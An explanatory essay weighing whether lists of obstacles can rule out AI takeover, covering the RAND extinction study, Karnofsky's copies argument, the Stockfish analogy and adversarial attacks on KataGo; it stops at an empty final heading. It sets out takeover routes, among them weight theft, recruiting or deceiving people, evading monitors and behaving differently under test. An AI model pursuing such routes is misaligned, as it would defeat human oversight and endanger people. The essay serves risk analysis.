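# Can a List of Obstacles Show That a Superintelligence Could Not Defeat Humanity?

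## The dispute over lists of obstacles

A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and strategy. Nobody has built one, but researchers have argued for years about what would happen if one came into conflict with people. Much of that argument concerns takeover, in which an AI gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Many who doubt that this could happen rely on an obstacle list, a set of named difficulties offered as reasons an AI could not take over. They argue, for instance, that experiments are slow, that machines depend on human labour, and that it is very hard to kill everyone. Others reply that no list drawn up by humans can settle the matter, because a stronger strategist finds moves its opponent cannot foresee, as a chess program does.

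Both "superintelligence" and "takeover" have stronger and weaker senses, and some disputes about obstacles are really about which sense is meant. The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of the book, quotes two of their descriptions of superintelligence. The first is a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and the second, which is much stronger, is a system "smarter than humanity collectively". A system could outperform every specialist in their own field and still be weaker than eight billion people who pool their knowledge, own the factories and command the armies. The definition above is the weaker one, which leaves open whether such a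 system would be superior to everyone together.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, described takeover in a set of lectures that Wiblin (2026) published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In Christiano's account, AI systems would be in charge the way humans are today, and a person who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could also happen without any deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone would die. The difficulty of killing the last survivors in remote places is a real obstacle to extinction, but it counts for very little against takeover, since conquerors have seldom needed to kill a whole population to rule it.

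### The sceptic and the chess program

The sceptic starts by observing that intelligence is not the same as power. A mind in a data centre has no hands, and it has to deal with slow deliveries, locked laboratories and suspicious people, each of which gives its opponents a chance to stop it. Kraus's review gives a fair sample of these obstacles. Developers who took warning signs seriously might catch an AI that was hiding its aims. Better security might keep it from stealing its own weights, the billions of numbers it would need to run a copy of itself elsewhere, and better security at biological laboratories might keep it from starting a pandemic. Cheap, fast language models could search its memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Even if an AI got past all this, it might need a long time to invent new weapons, and it might have to defeat billions of other capable AI agents as well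 as billions of humans. The online supplement to the book's sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, names further objections that Yudkowsky and Soares answer in print, including that an AI is stuck inside a computer and that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics.

Kraus concludes from these difficulties only that an AI's success is far from guaranteed. Other sceptics want to conclude that takeover is impossible, and a list of obstacles appeals to them because they can ask an expert whether each item is true. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, used this approach to study whether AI could cause human extinction. By comparison, someone who insists that a plan would succeed but cannot say what the plan is seems to offer nothing to check.

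Yudkowsky and Soares think this last complaint is wrong about what an outsider can predict. On the book's website, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they give the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. A human opponent can easily predict that Stockfish will win, but can't predict its moves, because that would require playing chess at least as well as it does. They hold that, similarly, as AIs that steer events in the real world get smarter, it becomes easier to predict that they will reach the outcome they are steering toward, even as their exact actions become harder to predict.

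If that is right, a person who finds every item on an obstacle list convincing is rather like a club chess player who sees no way for Stockfish to break through. The player's failure to see a way is weak evidence that there is none. Kraus quotes another of the book's comparisons, in which humanity is a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. An officer of that regiment could have given excellent reasons why no enemy would destroy it from beyond the horizon, and they would all have been true of the guns he knew. The sceptic can reply that Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, on a board whose rules both sides know, whereas the point of the obstacle list is that an AI would start without land, soldiers or hands.

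Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a route. Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later improves itself into a full superintelligence that invents microscopic self-replicating factories. Kraus identifies points in the story where more careful people could have made things harder for Sable. This is a reasonable criticism of the story, but it does less to weaken the claim that the story illustrates, because stopping Sable's plan rules out only that plan. Equally, the plan's success in the story is no evidence that it would work in reality, since a fiction writer can make every step succeed.

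### Two kinds of limit

Obstacle lists usually mix two kinds of limit. A universal limit, such as the conservation of energy, holds for every possible strategy, according to those who propose it. A route-by-route limit comes from examining particular strategies and judging that each would fail. For example, a householder can know that no burglar will walk through the wall without knowing anything about the burglar's methods. But to know that no burglar will get in by the front door, the back door or the cellar, someone has to check that those doors are locked.

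It helps to write out the two arguments. The one from a universal limit goes:

1. Every strategy for takeover requires some condition X.
2. No strategy can bring about X.
3. Therefore no strategy for takeover succeeds.

The one from route-by-route limits goes:

1. Strategies A, B and C would each fail.
2. There are no strategies besides A, B and C.
3. Therefore no strategy for takeover succeeds.

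Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. In the argument from a universal limit, the weak premise is usually that takeover requires X at all. No burglar can outrun light, but burglary doesn't require it. In the route-by-route argument, the weak premise is that A, B and C are all the strategies there are, which people who argue this way often leave unstated. A householder who has checked three doors may have missed a skylight, or the burglar may phone, pretend to be a locksmith and ask for the key. The Stockfish comparison gives some reason to doubt that a weaker player has thought of every strategy, but no reason to doubt a physical limit such as the conservation of energy.

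Some obstacles that look like universal limits depend partly on judgements about particular methods. For example, every strategy for takeover would plausibly need physical work from people, at least until robots could do it. But this would stop an AI only if it could not get people to do the work by any method, including paying them, deceiving them, threatening them or taking up their cause. In his second lecture, which Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that an AI working against a government could "recruit human allies" or play off people whose goals conflict. He added that it could spread confusion, so that a person on the street could not tell whether the trouble came from an AI or from a government or company abusing one. He may be wrong about how well this would work, but showing that the need for labour would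 stop an AI requires a second list of obstacles, to these methods.

Monitoring is a similar case. Reading everything an AI writes would interfere with nearly any plan it could have, whereas securing a biological laboratory closes only one or a few routes. But monitoring is this universal only if the monitors see every copy of the AI and recognise a plan when they see one. Christiano pointed out in the same week that AI systems can become aware of a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

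### Whether it would, whether it could, and what to do meanwhile

People who argue about takeover often fail to separate three questions: whether an AI would want to take over, whether it could, and what to do while nobody is sure whether it could. "Want" need not imply feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word to describe behavior, as one might say that Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps. Christiano divides his lectures the same way, with one evening on why AIs might try to take over, one on why they might succeed, and one on what people should do about it.

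For the first two questions the relation is a matter of simple probability:

P(takeover) = P(an AI tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attempt is one in four and the chance that an attempt succeeds is one in five. Multiplying the two gives a one in twenty chance of takeover. Evidence about what AI systems want bears on the first factor, which alignment researchers try to reduce by making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, while an obstacle list bears on the second. So arguing that an AI would have no reason to take over does not rebut the claim that it could, and examples of AI systems lying or cheating do not show that one would win a fight. A sound obstacle list would be very valuable because it would show that every attempt must fail. The chance of takeover would then be zero, and nobody would need to know what the AI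 wanted in order to rule it out.

A probability alone cannot settle what to do. Two people can agree that the risk is one in twenty and still disagree about whether to halt the development of more powerful systems, if one thinks mostly about the downsides of a halt and the other about an irreversible loss. Kraus finds the case for doom unproved but says that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

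### Why the question is live in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, leading models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR had added tasks that take humans far longer than the original ones, and it found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon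 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. Time horizons do not cover all intellectual work, since the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In mathematics, however, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196*. The fictional AI Sable can solve the same problem when its story opens, and a year ago Kraus still cited this as an example of how advanced Sable was.

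Observers disagree about how fast the rest will follow. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80 per cent of the speed-up coming from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more open and makes more modest claims. It reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and that humans remained central to the work. Naam, in *The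 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. In any case, faster AI research would only partly weaken the obstacle of slow experiments, because experiments on cell cultures, unlike those on programs, have to wait for more than a free computer.

Christiano gave that year's Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto in the second week of November. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported both men's warnings for Forbes Australia. Christiano's main warning was of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He put the chance of takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hoped it was much lower because he did not expect them to go that fast. In September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss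 of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

Those figures combine the chance that an AI would try with the chance that it would succeed, so they don't estimate how well the obstacles would hold. A closer figure appears in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the following week, in which Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development down. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a blunter view of ability from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects that AI systems that had been through a full cycle of improving themselves could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother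 Jones also reported that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested. Christiano told his audience that he had no quantitative model of takeover and no class of similar past events to reason from, and that any number was somebody's subjective opinion.

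## How a list of obstacles is argued: the RAND extinction study

One of the most careful obstacle lists in print is in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published in May 2025. Vermeer also described the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They also excluded lesser catastrophes, including any that left a few thousand survivors, because a population of that size could eventually revive the species.

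The RAND team started from the hypothesis that no scenario "can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". As Vermeer puts it, people are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed to be wiped out. The team then tried to refute the hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit three familiar dangers: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. This is a respectable method, since a single convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis. But the wording favours the sceptic. A scenario that might well work would not refute the hypothesis, because the threat has to be conclusive. The phrase "can be described" also makes the hypothesis partly about what people are able to describe, so a failure to refute it may only mean that the team did not think of the right scenario.

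### Nuclear war, disease and heat

The RAND study found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, and much of its argument is arithmetic. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI could launch them all, Vermeer writes, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, the explosions would throw up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The study also concluded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons at all, because the command systems have strict safeguards. It added that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions, or if an AI broke into the systems.

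Governments could remove those safeguards within a few years. The arithmetic is more robust, but it depends on the size of the arsenals. In an online forum discussion of the post *nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, participants largely agreed with the title. But after a commenter pointed out that the world held more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War and might do so again, its writer promised to make clear that the post concerned present risks.

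In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as things that could end humanity within 75 years, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. This may not contradict RAND, because the commission called the probability low and Vermeer wrote only that a nuclear war would "probably" leave survivors. Both can be right if the chance of extinction is, say, one in a hundred. But a reader of RAND's list who takes "probably" to mean "certainly" would wrongly rule out extinction by nuclear war.

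Disease came out worse. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

That is about two hundred times the few thousand people who could revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease could spare just one person in two million. The RAND researchers still thought that a deliberately designed disease could probably come close to killing everyone. The main obstacle they saw was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach those people in some other way. They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but said "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

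Heating the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The authors thought carbon dioxide alone would not cause extinction, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But far stronger greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them would leave people nowhere to go. The authors called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in it. So the three researchers kept their hypothesis because they could not see what an AI would contribute, not because they had found something that would stop it.

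The RAND researchers also acknowledged that an adversary might use several methods together, in which case no single method would have to kill nearly everyone, and that a population that had already collapsed might succumb to the next natural disaster. The three methods can be used in seven ways (each alone, three pairs, and all three together), and the study's main verdicts cover the three methods used alone. An obstacle to one method may not hinder another. For example, isolation protects a village from infection but does not protect its harvest.

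Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". Citing the study as proof that AI could not kill everyone therefore overstates its conclusion. Vermeer also rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because of the benefits people expect from AI.

### Four necessary conditions

The study contains a second argument, which does not depend on the choice of three threats. The authors hold that an AI could cause extinction only if it had all of the following:

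1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computer systems that control machinery, such as chemical plants or weapons;
3. a way to keep running once no people are left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to win people's help and escape notice.

If the AI lacked any one of these, Vermeer writes, its extinction project would fail. That would make it a universal limit, whereas the verdicts on nuclear war, disease and heat are route-by-route limits. It would be a powerful result if it held. Write E for extinction caused by an AI and A₁ to A₄ for the AI's having each of the four. If E requires all four, then

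P(E) ≤ P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃ and A₄) ≤ the smallest of the four probabilities

Suppose that the chance of any AI managing without human maintainers by 2035 (A₃) were 2 per cent. If every route to extinction needed A₃, the chance of extinction by AI before then could be no higher than 2 per cent, whether or not the four conditions were independent. But if some route does not need A₃, the bound becomes 2 per cent plus the probability of extinction by such a route, and the sceptic has to search for routes again.

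The RAND team did not claim that AI will always lack one of the four requirements. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets them all, perhaps unintentionally. He also says that the team identified the four while analysing the three threats. This is a reason for caution, because a fourth threat might not require what these three have in common, unless there is some independent reason to expect that it would. Even the three do not match perfectly. The Sociable's summary lists the minimum requirements for heating the climate as the objective, large-scale manufacturing and concealment, but not survival without maintainers.

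The objective is the easiest of the four to doubt. The RAND authors argue that nobody could carry out any of their scenarios by accident, which is fair, because survivors would scatter and someone would have to hunt them down deliberately. But in September 2026 Soares told CNN about another path, reported in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. AIs that didn't care about people, and had almost any goal that more computers would help them achieve, might transform the world until people could no longer live in it. They would not have to hunt for survivors. People have wiped out other species this way, by clearing forests for farmland. The central thesis of Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is that catastrophe does not require an intention to harm. The objective might also belong to a person using an obedient AI.

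Integration with physical systems is necessary only if it means that the AI must affect the physical world somehow. The AI need not control machinery itself, since people could operate it on the AI's behalf. The Sociable reports that RAND's own account of the disease scenario allows for human assistance in place of capable robots. But requiring only some effect on the physical world excludes very little. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a text-only interface gives a system indirect influence when people act on what it writes.

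The requirement that an AI be able to do without human maintainers looks much more solid. An AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon lose its electricity, and the authors think it would still have work to do then. However, their third threat suggests an exception. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet after the last data centre had shut down. An AI indifferent to its own survival could therefore skip this condition. The exception may be rare, because most goals give an AI a reason to keep running, but even an AI with such a goal may only have to wait until it can do without people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a self-preserving AI that was still too weak to disempower people might strike a mutually beneficial deal with them, which would probably last only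 until it had the capabilities for a takeover.

The AI needs persuasion and secrecy as long as people can stop it and would want to. An AI with a willing human partner would not have to persuade that person, and one that had grown stronger than its opponents could act openly. So the condition applies early in a plan, while the AI is weak, which may well be when people have their best chance of stopping it.

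None of the four is both strictly necessary and demanding. They are still useful as warning signs, since most plans described so far would need most of them. Specialists who study loss of control, which is close to takeover, have been more reluctant to treat any list as complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that experts disagree on what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require, and it describes its table of relevant capabilities as non-exhaustive. The report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarised that assessment and listed what the systems would have to get much better at: long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It added that there were recent examples of AI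 agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Axios' list includes neither an objective of extinction nor survival without human maintainers.

### Control needs far fewer deaths than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a reply to RAND the following month. It objected that the authors gave no reason why a future AI should confine itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate. In the Observatory's view they had tried to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves. Its other objection, that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone, does not depend on superior intelligence at all. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of 9 million surrendered:

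1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01 per cent

RAND's hypothetical disease kills 99.99 per cent of humanity without causing extinction. Defeat can take far fewer deaths. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population and was enough to make the Netherlands surrender.

The bombs worked because a German army was already in the country and could go on to destroy other cities, and the sceptic says an AI would not have an army. The occupation also ended after five years, so it was not lasting control. But the example does show that the number of deaths is a poor measure of how hard it is to take control. It also shows why the need for human maintainers is a much weaker argument against takeover than against extinction. Dutch railwaymen and engineers kept the country running under the occupation, so the occupier did not need to replace them.

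The Observatory adds that an AI that already had control could cause extinction later, if it wanted to, by any means and at any pace. RAND's best obstacle to extinction by disease is that frightened communities would isolate themselves, but this assumes that people are still free to organise their own defence. An AI that had ruled for decades could find those communities. The study may therefore understate even the risk of extinction, because all three of its threats begin with mass killing rather than conquest.

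The RAND study states plainly that it is about extinction, so it would be a mistake to use it as evidence that takeover is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that extinction needs its own argument, since even the collapse of civilisation would not by itself kill everyone.

### Should the critics have to name a route?

Sceptics can reply that critics who think three routes are too few should name a fourth. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they begin to resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, called the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He said it might do for a debate, but legislation needs a chain of physical evidence. Soares, in the same Scripps News story, treated the details as irrelevant.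 He said the AI he worries about would not need to take anyone's nuclear weapons, because it could start from almost nothing and end up with its own, or with something more advanced.

Khlaaf has a point about the form of the claim. RAND's hypothesis that no scenario can be described is the better scientific claim in one respect, because a single good scenario would refute it, whereas no finite search can refute the claim that some strategy would work. But it is fair to demand a route only from someone who asserts that one exists. Soares does assert this, since he thinks the death of everyone is the most likely outcome, and he should give the sceptic some positive reason to believe it. The Observatory's objection to the study requires less, because a proof of safety is incomplete if it covers three cases and nothing limits an AI to those three.

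Naming a route would not settle the matter either, because the sceptic could find an obstacle to it and add it to the list. The list would then have four blocked routes instead of three. Publishing a good plan for killing everyone would also be dangerous. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the company's approach to safety, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times.

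### Winning by numbers

One well-known argument that AI could take over outlines a route using only moves that people could foresee. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He defines defeat broadly, as humans being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He supposes that AIs are no smarter than people, that each can do whatever a skilled human could do working remotely from a computer, and that for some reason they coordinate to overthrow humanity.

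The argument turns on the fact that training such a system takes vastly more computing power than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same machines to run copies. If C is the computation that training took, r is what one copy uses per second and t is the number of seconds in a year, the number of copies that the machines' output could run for a year is

N = C ÷ (r × t)

If, for example, C is 10³⁰ operations and r is 10¹⁴ operations per second, then N is roughly 300 million, since a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. Karnofsky, working from a report by Cotra, also estimates several hundred million copies. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, and their number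 might reach billions.

N is sensitive to its inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computation to do a person's work, N would fall from 300 million to 30 million. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against measuring strength by the number of copies, since copies of one model may share the same weaknesses and may coordinate badly. If a model misunderstands an engineering problem, running a hundred thousand copies of it is not much better than running one.

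Karnofsky concedes that switching off the servers, the sceptic's obvious answer, would make things harder for the AIs, but he doubts that it would be enough. They might use deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later to recruit people to rent property and servers for them. Or they might appear to be working for the company that owned the machines while using them for themselves. He answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by comparing them to hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Few people, he argues, would find it reassuring that these attackers were not here in person.

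Ordinary people and organisations already take every step in this story: they earn money, hire helpers, rent buildings and lie to employers. The story is therefore much easier to examine than Soares's picture of an AI that starts from almost nothing, and less open to Xing's charge of handwaving. A sceptic has to dispute particular premises, and the weakest is that the AIs would coordinate. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument, and his answer to the idea that rival AIs would keep one another in check depends on it. He says that the total number and resources of AIs, compared with those of humans, are what matter, which is true if the AIs act together. If developers could build AIs that reliably reported one another's plots, many of the 300 million copies would be helping to defend humanity.

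## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Chess players have a formula for predicting results that ignores the moves altogether. It uses the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that comes from a player's past results. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Players with equal ratings expect half a point each, and every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-rated player by ten.

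Suppose that a casual player rated 1100 sits down against an engine rated 3549. The difference is 2,449 points, so the player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(2449/400)) ≈ 1/1,300,000

or about one point in 1.3 million games. The exact figure deserves little trust. Nobody has played enough games to check it, and engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. In 1.3 million games the engine's computer would probably crash more than once, so the player's best hope lies outside chess. For the best humans the figures are less extreme. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, puts Stockfish at 3700 and the human record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. That gives Carlsen about one point in 112 games, which would probably come from two draws.

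### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky explored how such knowledge is possible in two blog posts in October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. In the second, he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both, but he still believes that Kasparov is better. He says this belief consists of the probability he assigns to final positions that are wins for Kasparov.

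His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts where the car will end up. To do that, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the roads.

Some readers thought this unremarkable. One pointed out that a pinball's path is unpredictable too, though everyone knows it will end in the hole. Another, in the 2012 discussion thread *SEQ RERUN Belief in Intelligence*, noted that nobody can predict each coin toss, but a long series will come out close to half heads. The probability of heads on each toss is enough to predict the total. But a novice's probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves would predict the wrong winner, because a player who picked moves at random from the novice's guesses would play like a novice and lose. To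 predict the winner, the novice has to know what Kasparov is trying to do and how often he succeeds.

A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches the heating on and off according to the temperature. This explains well why the prediction works, and it suggests when it would fail. The room stays at 20 degrees only if the heater is powerful enough for the weather. Similarly, the friend's driving skill doesn't help if the only bridge is down.

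### Why a weaker player cannot list a stronger player's strategies

Yudkowsky (2015) generalized the point about Stockfish in *Cognitive uncontainability*, arguing that a weaker player must fail to predict some of a stronger player's moves. This is correct, but it does not show how many moves the weaker player will miss, or that the missed moves decide the game. A player might foresee 39 moves out of 40 and lose because of the one they missed, or foresee few of them and still draw in a blocked position. Applied to an obstacle list, the argument shows that whoever wrote the list could not have anticipated everything a superintelligence would do, but it does not show that what they missed includes a way to win.

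People can also miss a solution because they lack the relevant facts, not just because they fail to calculate. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running cold river water over the surfaces, but would not recognise the sketch as a solution, because the design depends on facts that nobody knew then. In chess, by contrast, both players know all the rules, but the stronger player knows more of what follows from them, as a footnote in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains. A surprising move by the stronger player is therefore evidence about the game, and a novice who thinks that Stockfish has blundered should first suspect their own judgement.

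But surprise alone is not a sign of strength. Yudkowsky notes that an AI less competent than people might still be unpredictable because it searches among strategies they find hard to think about. He also accepts that people can easily know some limits on a superior player. Someone who has learned noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, and a novice can be sure that a chess program will not knock over the board.

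### What the inference needs

To go from "A is much stronger than B" to "A will beat B", one needs roughly the following:

1. a record of results that measures how much stronger A is;
2. a starting position that does not already favour B heavily;
3. a contest with enough room for skill;
4. little luck, or enough repetition for luck to even out;
5. an opponent like those against whom A earned the record.

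Stockfish against a human meets all five. An AI against humanity clearly meets only the third.

No AI has fought humanity, so there is no record from which to calculate a rating. Tests of programming and mathematics measure skills that would be useful in such a conflict, but they do not provide a rating for the conflict itself. A superintelligence is by definition better at strategy than the best humans, but the definition does not specify how much better, and the size of the advantage matters a great deal. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 50 points above the opponent has an expected score of only 57 per cent.

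The sceptic's case is strongest on the starting position, because an AI would begin without an army. Chess players have measured how far skill can make up for a worse start, in games where the stronger player begins with pieces missing.

The real world is far richer than chess and leaves plenty of room for skill. Even noughts and crosses leaves more room than it seems to, if the player can act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face, which the opponent could not prevent by playing perfectly.

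Luck is harder to judge, and it matters less over many games than in one. Someone who wins 55 per cent of single games would win a best-of-101 match about 84 per cent of the time and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An AI that could drop a failing plan unnoticed and start another would be playing something like a long match, so luck would matter less than if people shut it down after its first visible failure. Some of the luck comes from chaos, which makes certain systems unpredictable no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

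The last condition is easy to overlook because a strong player's usual opponents all play more or less sensibly. Researchers have tested what happens when an opponent does not.

### The program that beat KataGo and lost to amateurs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat KataGo without playing better Go.

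The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they had no access to its weights. As the adversary improved, they gave it stronger versions of KataGo to play.

Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Because this could be dismissed as a trick with the rules, the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and they trained a new one.

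Training the new adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. At 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far it looks ahead, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the adversary beat it in 97 per cent of games. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end home computers, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

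Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because they give each player a single number. If the adversary's rating came only from its games against KataGo, its score of 97 per cent would place it more than 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every professional.

People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

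KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested how well this and two other defences held up against newly trained adversaries. One was to alternate attack and defence for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was the cause of the weakness. These were the results for ring attacks when the defending program was looking well ahead:

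| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| More of the same training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Still more (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
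| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows differ in how much training went into each attack, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The defences did make attacks harder, but none made the program safe. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Blocking a known attack was easy, but the protection did not carry over to the next variant, even when a human could barely tell the two apart. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces its own style of play may never learn to handle some positions.

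### Which side is humanity on?

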